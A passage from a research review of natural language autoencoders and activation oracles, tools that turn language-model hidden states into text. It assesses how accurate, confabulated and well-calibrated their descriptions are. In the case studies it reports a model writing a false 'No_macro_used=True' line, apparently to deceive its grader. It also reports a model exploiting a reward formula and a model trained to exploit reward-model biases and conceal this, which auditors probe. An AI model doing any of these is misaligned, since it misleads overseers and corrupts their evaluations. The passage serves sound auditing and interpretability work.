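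They also tried replacing the whole state at the newline with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

A researcher could make a similar edit with a vocabulary projection by subtracting the output matrix's row for "rabbit" from its row for "mouse" and adding the result to the same state. If this edit also worked about half the time, the paragraph around the word would have contributed nothing to the steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were not trying to beat other steering methods, and their experiment doesn't show whether the paragraph contributed.

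### A user who seemed to be Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

They then examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned the others. The researchers therefore suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

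Here the descriptions contained information that the input text apparently did not. A reader who saw only the English words before "vodka" would have had no reason to think of Russian. The later discovery of the faulty data confirms the diagnosis with evidence from outside the NLA.

It is not certain that the target, rather than the verbalizer, inferred from English text that the user was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their NLAs from versions of Claude that have had supervised fine-tuning or a little reinforcement learning, and the faulty data came from the fine-tuning stage. If this verbalizer had learned from the same data, it might have made the inference itself. Its description would still have helped the researchers find the fault, but it would be weaker evidence about what the target's hidden state contained.

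A single-token readout could have given the researchers much the same lead. A lens that ranked "Russian" highly throughout an English prompt would have been just as surprising. The researchers measured the effect across the five conversations by searching the descriptions for references to languages, which amounts to counting single words. The descriptions' full sentences did make it clearer that the supposed Russian was the user, rather than the topic or a character in a story.

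### Graders and rewards

In another case, from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

A lens might have ranked "grader" or "trick" highly, but neither word would have shown that the false line was meant to trick the grader, so this is the case study where sentences seem to add the most. It is also one of the hardest to check, because the instruction and the script are both in the transcript, and a language model that read them could easily guess that the line was there to deceive someone. The verbalizer is also a language model, and could have made the same guess from a state that contained only the broken rule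 and the false line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied a simpler case in Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions of the token at the end of the formula mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, built a steering vector as they had for the rhyme, and added it at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often than with a random vector.

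This is better causal evidence than the mouse example because the edit contained nothing about odd numbers, so the model had to use the changed information to produce one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like an extra instruction that even numbers lose points. On that reading, the state affects the answer, but it could be a representation of the task rather than a belief.

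The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

A lens could display "even" and "reward", since both are single words, but it would be harder to tell from a list of tokens whether even numbers gain or lose the reward. The prompt states this outright, so the description added no information about the rule itself. It did suggest that the model was taking the rule into account, and the steering experiment supports that.

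### False details about the right subject

Invented details like the white jacket are typical of NLA descriptions. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims about the text and check them against it. This method can't check claims about what the model is thinking.

Claims about the general theme were true most often, followed by claims about particular names, then quotations and other details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included the claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This is the Korean title of the annals of the Joseon dynasty, but it did not appear in the passage.

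The training objective may explain why these errors are so common. A specific name gives the reconstructor a lot of information in a word or two. The name of a sixteenth-century Korean king, for example, conveys Korea, the period, the court and a historical style, so including it can bring ĥ closer to h even if the text never mentions him.

To test how much each claim contributed, the researchers deleted it and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so an auditor can't use the reconstructor to check an individual sentence.

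The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so further training may not remove them. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject rather than to whether it is true. True claims tend to be closest, followed by related false ones. This explanation fits both the deletion results and the flat share of false claims.

Repetition is a more practical guide to accuracy. The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. When reading NLA output, they therefore give more weight to themes than to single details. But neighbouring descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer generates all of them from similar states, so its biases will recur too.

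Training can remove the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built NLAs for Qwen3-8B and used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. But when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The version trained for accuracy mentioned an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". That is correct, but a reader would learn nearly as much from the tokens "Korean", "university" and "event".

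Adding the reward only for a short final phase worked better. Accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

### A hidden motive, and the layer where it shows

The most demanding test of the original NLAs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

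To succeed, an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models; finding the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that agents with no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

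In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response and found references to known reward model biases. The NLA helped the agent connect a behaviour to the motive behind it, but didn't help it find more of the odd behaviours. That connection is hard to express in a list of tokens. "Chocolate", "reward" and "bias" might all appear in such a list without showing that the model added the chocolate because of the bias.

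The NLA was trained only on general text, but its two models started as copies of the model with the hidden motive, so the verbalizer's own weights could have contained information about the Oxford study. If a hidden state represented only chocolate in an omelette, the verbalizer could have added the rest, just as Li and colleagues' verbalizer added facts about people the target model had never encountered.

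A comparison between layers is some evidence against this. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. If knowledge in the verbalizer's weights were enough to connect chocolate with reward models, those descriptions should have included the connection too. Previous work with sparse autoencoders also found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer and not at later ones. The hidden states at the earlier layer probably contained the motive, though separately trained NLAs can differ for other reasons.

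An NLA can miss a motive completely because it reads the wrong layer, and readers can't tell from its fluent description that anything is missing. All the NLAs in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main evaluations read the layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they applied an NLA to Taboo models. They had trained it only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, but for six of the secret words, it named the word more reliably from an early-layer state than from a layer-24 state. When they gave the verbalizer the states from layers 8 to 35 together, it did better on those six words and about as well as or better than the original on their other tests.

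Applying a lens at every layer takes less compute than generating descriptions, but the logit lens's output is often hard to read in the layers just before the middle.

### Against a reader with the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored their NLAs on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's gender or occupation. The scores generally rose during reinforcement learning, but sometimes only a little, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other, because they expect a language model with the full text to do well on all five tasks.

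Bazzani and Mossing ran the missing comparison on three harder questions. After removing texts that gave the answer away, they had Qwen3-8B identify the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period in which a passage of prose was written. Qwen answered either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states at four to eight positions in the text. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

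Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was from the descriptions, even though the descriptions appeared to clearly beat a text-only baseline. The clues to the writer's native language were therefore in the essay, and Qwen had failed to use them when asked. In Li and colleagues' terms, the descriptions provided no privileged information, since a good enough reader could identify the language without the hidden states.

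Someone auditing Qwen would still find it useful to know whether its states distinguish a Japanese writer from a Thai one when Qwen itself can't tell them apart. The comparison doesn't quite show this either, because the verbalizer had trained on lists of features that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for 100,000 documents, while the Qwen that read the essays had no such training. The verbalizer may have learned from Sonnet how to recognise a non-native writer and applied this to whatever the states preserved of the essay. A better baseline would be a Qwen fine-tuned on the same lists, but with text as its input.

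Another of their tests concerned the target's behaviour rather than its input. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers repeated it without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then read a description of Qwen's hidden state at the final mark and tried to judge whether the mark had caused the error.

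This is harder to tell from the text, which is similar whether or not the hint worked. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither more training nor any of the improvements to the NLA helped after that. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little about what the model would have done otherwise. They point to *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which found that NLAs and several other methods for reading hidden states did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

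Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less informative. After the first 100 steps, scores declined on the historical period of a text and on the method behind a maths answer, while the reconstruction kept improving. The NLA was probably replacing useful content with content that better identified the vector. The researchers saw an extreme form of this when they gave a verbalizer the states of 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions copied 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. Copied phrases help the reconstructor but tell a reader who has the text nothing new.

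### Describing the difference between two models

Auditors often have copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning and want to know what changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs can describe the difference between the two models' states for the same input. Bersia and Gaintseva had applied the logit lens to an average of such differences.

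Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. These NLAs had been trained only on ordinary states, so the researchers first used word analogies to test whether the NLAs could describe sums and differences of states. For instance, they took the state for "Greece", subtracted the one for "Athens" and added the one for "Baghdad". With states taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, here "Iraq", and the subtracted word hardly ever appeared.

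"Baghdad" might suggest "Iraq" without any arithmetic, so the researchers looked separately at the analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the answer. The rate was still 77% to 82%. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to the direction of a difference, but it doesn't show an advantage over a token list, because each answer is one word. The experiments that made such analogies well known just looked up the word vector nearest to the result.

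They then tested Taboo models, with 20 secret words for each of the four original models. The user prompts were neutral requests that never mentioned the secret word. The secret word appeared most often in descriptions of tokens that come before the user's prompt, such as those in "You are a helpful assistant." The hidden states at these tokens can't depend on later text, so they are the same for every user prompt, and the fine-tuned model hasn't yet written anything.

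As with Bersia and Gaintseva's fixed reply, the verbalizer can't have inferred the word from hints. For most of the Taboo models, the NLAs' descriptions included the word at one or more of these positions, though the researchers counted a success if any of four descriptions contained it. Success rates were lower for tokens in the user's prompt, mostly under 30%.

The researchers also checked how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of the other Taboo models. Most words rarely did, but "book" was an exception. For Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret. The NLA apparently produces "book" by default, so its success on the "book" model is little evidence that it detected the secret. The 98% that Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle scored on "book" also looks less impressive as a result, although their oracle and target were different models.

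Subtracting the original model may not be necessary. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLAs directly to the states of 12 Taboo models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared NLAs with a method based partly on the logit lens, but on a different task. The targets were three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad advice, much like the ones in Karvonen and colleagues' test. The competing method, the Activation Difference Lens, applies the logit lens, Patchscopes and steering to the same kind of difference. An agent read each method's output and wrote down what it thought the fine-tuning had changed, without talking to the model. A baseline agent had no such output but could send the models up to five prompts.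 The average grades, from 1 to 5, were:

| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA beat the baseline but did worst of the three methods that use hidden states. Its descriptions often mentioned the topic, but only in passing. They tended to open with the text's genre and format, as in "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". Because genre came up in nearly every description, the agent took it for the main finding. The focus on genre probably goes back to the warm start, where Claude listed whatever would help to predict the next words.

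A short list with "invest" and "risk" at the top might have helped the agent more than these paragraphs did. We can't confirm this from the experiment, because the Activation Difference Lens also steers the model and gives the agent the resulting text, and the grades don't separate the effect of that text from the effect of the token lists. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, with only three models and five gradings of each. On bad medical advice, for example, the NLA scored about the same as the Activation Difference Lens and well above the oracle.

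## Fluent descriptions that are false: training and confidence tests

A false claim in a generated description reads like a true one. Reconstruction training would reduce false claims if a verbalizer needed true statements to convey a hidden state. Even without that, readers could discount low-confidence claims if the verbalizer were less confident when it was wrong. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

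### Warm starts made of false statements

NLA training begins with Claude's guesses about what a model would represent at the end of a text. Two researchers repeated Anthropic's training procedure several times on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only these guesses.

In the simplest version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

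So an NLA doesn't keep repeating whatever its teacher often wrote. But the sentence probably disappeared because it was useless, not because it was false. It was the same for every hidden state, so it didn't help the reconstructor, and it used up part of the description's 150-token limit.

The researchers then tried false statements that vary with the text. They asked Claude to pick out the important features of each text and write something related but untrue. For an advert for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA on these guesses and one on normal guesses, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

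| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (FVE) after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the NLA with the false start were implausible, yet it rebuilt hidden states almost as well as the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA's claims slightly more plausible, though not steadily, and made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

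A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that any given sentence is true. These two NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, but one makes plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than either (0.61), and 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, although the target models and the judging differed.

However, Claude's false guesses almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the part of each normal guess that deals with the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. So the experiment shows that a correct last word surrounded by related falsehoods can be enough, which is less surprising than if falsehoods alone had been enough. This is still a problem for the reader, who already knows the last word. A logit lens that ranks the input token first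 is uninformative in the same way.

### More useful and more often false

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions gain useful content and false claims at the same time. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and used one language model to test how useful the descriptions were and how many of their claims the text supported.

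For usefulness, this judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text. To check that it needed more than the topic, Lek and colleagues also gave it the description of a very similar text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but have different answers to the question of who lent the book. The score is

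log [ p(correct answer | right description) / p(correct answer | other description) ]

A description that says only that a book was lent scores zero. Depending on the model, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. This means the right description at first made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as likely as the other description did, and later 3 to 11 times as likely.

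This is good evidence that descriptions contain more than the topic. Some of the extra content may be relations, which a list of single tokens can't express. But the score doesn't isolate relations, because the questions also covered tense, sentiment and the presence of names. The score also doesn't show that sentences are the best way to extract this information. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, linear probes classified hidden states better than Chalnev's similar method did.

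The judge also compared each claim with the text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims had no support in the text or conflicted with it. One text included "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA's description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader would learn from this description that the text gives someone's real name, but all three names are wrong.

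The 76% to 93% figure probably overstates the errors, because a correct claim about what the model expects next would also lack support in the preceding text. In the retrained NLAs, FVE rose along with a combined measure of false claims and bad writing, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to bring more false claims.

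### Changing the reward

To reduce false descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims, but the descriptions became vaguer unless the reward came late in training. A simpler proposal has so far appeared only in a forum post, whose author says a full paper is in preparation.

The author trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B in the usual way and found that about 90% of its specific claims (names, numbers and quotations) had no support in the text. The author then rewrote 400 descriptions to test which parts the reconstructor used. Replacing names and numbers with others of the same kind, such as "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while changing the topic and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. Most of the information the reconstructor used was therefore in the specific details, even though most of those details were false.

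The new reward adds a term g, the share of names, numbers and similar items in the description that also occur in the text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake is in the text, g is 0.5. Over 800 more training steps, g rose from 0.12 to 0.42 while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. A panel of language models picked the new version in 84% of comparisons.

These results come from one model. A verbalizer can also raise g by copying names from the text, and a correct name can still appear in a false statement. More seriously, this reward penalises names that are in the hidden state but not in the text. When Anthropic's NLA described a Russian speaker before the prompt gave any sign of one, "Russian" was the most informative word in the description, but this reward would probably have counted it as an error. Rewarding agreement with the text makes descriptions safer to rely on, but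 it also pushes them towards what a text-only baseline could have produced.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried a reward that doesn't have this problem. The reward counts a claim as grounded if changing only that claim worsens the reconstruction by more than a set threshold. In Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims met this standard. Training the verbalizer with this reward raised its score, but a separate audit found no improvement. The verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences.

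The 2% is a lower bound, since a control test detected only 28% of the topics that the states did contain. It is compatible with the large effect of replacing names in the forum post, because the post's author replaced all the names in a description at once. If several names suggest the same place or period, the reconstructor can do without any one of them.

The same paper reports that the model's own output head picks up specific details in late layers. A lens might therefore show the right name at a layer where the NLA gives a false one.

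Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which doesn't use the input text either. The ordinary reward depends only on the average of all the states that fit a description. Suppose a state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the best possible reconstruction doesn't improve. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the state as well as the description, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right", and the verbalizer earns a reward for including that word.

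| Target model | Unsupported or false claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those from ordinary training and made fewer false claims, but most of their claims still lacked support. Many of the unsupported claims were already there after the warm start, and Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase that ordinary training causes.

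### How to read an oracle's confidence

Activation oracles normally don't indicate how likely their answers are to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared several ways to estimate this. They used 20 Taboo models for each of four oracles, all trained with Karvonen and colleagues' recipe. With 100 prompts for each target model and three wordings of the question, each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle. As before, an oracle that ignored the hidden states could be right at most 5% of the time.

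They used two main measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The table gives ECE first, then AUROC:

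| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
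| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Choice from the 20 secret words | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

The confidence that an oracle writes did not show whether its answer was right. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, but only 22% of its answers were right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the two, about 78 percentage points. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to a habit that chat models learn in training. The probabilities that the oracle assigns to its words are more informative. When they asked it to choose a label from "very low" to "very high", the most likely label was nearly always "very high", but the exact probability of that label helped to separate right answers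 from wrong ones.

Torrielli and colleagues also varied the strength of the inserted vector and checked whether the answer stayed the same. This test did no better than chance on Gemma-2-9B (AUROC 0.495) and worse than resampling on the other three models. Another method, which measured how readily a sampling procedure accepted changes to the answer, had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. The oracle tends to put most of its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

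Scoring only the 20 possible words gave the best results, raising accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and the oracle often wrote something generic like "secret" or "password". In 32% to 48% of these cases, the right word still scored highest among the 20.

This method has the oracle rank single words, which makes it a kind of vocabulary projection. The ranked list contained more than the oracle's written answer did, so a word's absence from a description is weak evidence that the oracle detected no trace of it. Torrielli and colleagues did not give a lens the same shortlist, which would probably have helped it too. In Bersia and Gaintseva's fixed-reply test, for example, "leaf" ranked 138th among 151,936 tokens and could easily have come first in a shortlist of 20.

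How well an oracle works depends on the layer, as it does for NLAs. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle could read the secret word from layers between about 24% and 50% of the way through the model. On Qwen3.6-27B, it could read the word from about layer 37 to layer 58 of 64, and was at chance before layer 28.

### Keeping only the answers that agree

If the set of possible answers is unknown, resampling is the most reliable option. The researcher asks the same question about the same hidden state many times and measures confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. Ten samples worked almost as well as twenty.

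In a similar test, *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that an oracle named the Taboo word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 100 questions, this filter would reduce the wrong answers from about 53 to one and the right answers from about 47 to 18.

Agreement between samples works well on Taboo because only the hidden states make the oracle favor the right word. In other tasks, something else often favors a particular answer. Li and colleagues' verbalizer placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan because of a strong association with his name, and ten samples would probably all have given the same answer. Resampling exposes random guesses but not biases, so it needs the wrong-state control as well.

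### AObench and the problem of vague answers

Answers can also agree because they are too vague to be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* introduces AObench, a set of 11 tests that scores vagueness and hallucination separately. Other tests include naming a Taboo word, predicting a number in a sum, noticing that a puzzle lacks a vital fact, and predicting whether the model is about to revise its reasoning.

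An oracle could again answer by recovering the text, so one AObench task uses states from identical tokens that follow different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that recovered only those tokens would give the same answer each time. But an oracle could still pass by recovering the earlier text, so the task doesn't fully rule out answers based on recovered text.

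The training data address the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle gets hidden states from the first part only, so copying that part's words shouldn't help it much in answering the question.

On the task about revised reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the last token's hidden state. With the last 50 states it scored 2.10, which was better than Qwen3-8B did with the full text, though Qwen had not been trained on such questions. In an early run, the researchers also trained a model on the same objective with the text in place of the hidden states, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this run too uncertain to be strong evidence. A careful version would be very informative, because most tests of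 verbalizers lack this text-only baseline.

With the paper's changes to the conversations, layers and insertion strength, the oracle's overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where chance is 0. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement but still low. Hallucinations seemed to get worse at first, because more specific claims are more likely to be wrong in a way a judge can detect. Apart from that early drop, the hallucination score (where higher is better) rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. That score also counts tasks such as predicting a hidden number, so part of the gain comes from greater accuracy rather than fewer invented details.

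Giving the oracle states from more token positions also reduced hallucinations, roughly in proportion. But the judges were noisy, and several scores depended on the wording of the prompt.

### When a lens is wrong

A lens's errors are usually easier to spot than a verbalizer's. Bersia and Gaintseva's lens produced generic assistant tokens, which a reader wouldn't mistake for a secret, but a verbalizer's wrong answer "Kristopher Ellis" looks like a real finding. Some verbalizer errors are also unconvincing, such as "password" for the secret word, but longer descriptions contain many more specific claims that could mislead.

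The lens can also mislead, either because it is biased or because a reader who searches 50 tokens for something meaningful may find it by chance. But the lens scores every token, so the reader can see whether a word scores far above the next tokens or only slightly above them. A verbalizer also computes probabilities for its words, but the description doesn't include them. Nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of output misleads people.

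### Checking a single description

A reader who has only the description and the input text can check names, numbers and quotations. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic, in its announcement of NLAs, called errors in such details easy to catch this way but admitted that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Contradictions, such as the three real names given for Jonn Hart, can reveal an error even without the text.

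A reader who can run the verbalizer can sample several descriptions of the same hidden state, then do the same for a state from an unrelated text. A claim that recurs only for the original state probably depends on that state. It may still be false, because an NLA trained on false statements could repeat a false claim each time it describes that state.

A separately trained reconstructor can help detect this. In the artificial setting of *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the false statements that served as a private code, while a separately trained one relied on 8% to 23%. Both relied on the true statements. Training a second reconstructor takes work, but once trained, it can check any description from the same NLA.

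An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no labelled examples for calibrating the oracle. The auditor can still use word probabilities and agreement to decide which answers to investigate first. But to find out whether the model acts on a supposed motive, the auditor has to change the hidden state or the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

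## Maths problems solved in a single forward pass

A solution to a maths problem has a method and a chain of intermediate values, which don't fit in one token. If sentences have an advantage over token lists anywhere, they should have it here. An evaluation posted on the Alignment Forum in July 2026 tested whether verbalizers can describe such a solution when the model never writes it down. The researchers made models answer competition problems immediately, so any working had to happen in a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model's layers). They then looked for the unwritten steps in the verbalizers' descriptions of the hidden state.

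A reader with only the text could solve the problem independently, so a correct solution in a description doesn't show that the target model solved it that way. Wrong answers are a better test. If the model answers 10 when the right answer is 4, solving the problem correctly won't explain why it answered 10.

### Problems, models and grades

The dataset has 907 mostly easy problems. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school pupils, and about 300 from fairly obscure Hungarian high-school competitions. The models may have memorised very similar problems and could therefore recall some answers without working them out.

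The prompt gave ten solved examples and then stated the problem five times, which makes the models slightly more accurate. The researchers saved the hidden state at the last position before the answer and passed it to the open NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which read a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. The last position was a sensible choice because stopping it from using most of the computation at the positions between the problem and the answer had a fairly small effect.

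Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the researchers took the median grade. The graders judged whether the description revealed the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the method, the intermediate values, a coherent line of reasoning, and any mistake that led to the output. There were five grades:

- **Absent:** the description contains nothing of the kind.
- **Spurious:** it contains something, but this is clearly noise.
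- **Ambiguous:** it contains a possible match, with so much noise that readers could be seeing what they hope to see.
- **Lax:** one candidate stands out, despite some noise.
- **Strict:** there is one candidate and no noise.

The graders agreed almost perfectly about outputs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.985 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less about intermediate values (0.59) and mistakes (0.52), so those grades are only a rough guide.

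### What the descriptions revealed

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. The models may have been guessing on the rest, which would leave no working to describe, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of these. Qwen2.5's descriptions were much worse than the other two models' and revealed almost nothing useful.

| The description | Gemma, correct output | Gemma, wrong output | Llama, correct output | Llama, wrong output |
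|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles out the output | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

A description can mention the model's output without identifying it, because descriptions tend to end with a list of possible answers. A plain text search for the output predicted more than 98% of the grades for whether a description mentioned it. Many of the answers are small whole numbers, so some mentions will be chance matches. Even when the output was correct, fewer than half of the descriptions let a reader tell with reasonable confidence which candidate it was.

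Seven descriptions for each model (16%) contain something like step-by-step reasoning. One of the best examples came from a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's description gave the formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), the value 14/7 and the answer 2. It also gave the wrong answers 1.5, 2.8 and 1.4, but it included the correct working, which no single token could express.

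A correct formula in a description doesn't prove that the model used it. When the question was how many diagonals an octagon has, the description gave the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer 20, but neither of the intermediate values, 5 and 40. Gemma may have remembered the 20 and recalled the formula without using it. There is weak evidence against this. Gemma can evaluate the formula for n = 8 under the same conditions, and in descriptions of successive layers the formula appears at layer 38, one layer before the answer.

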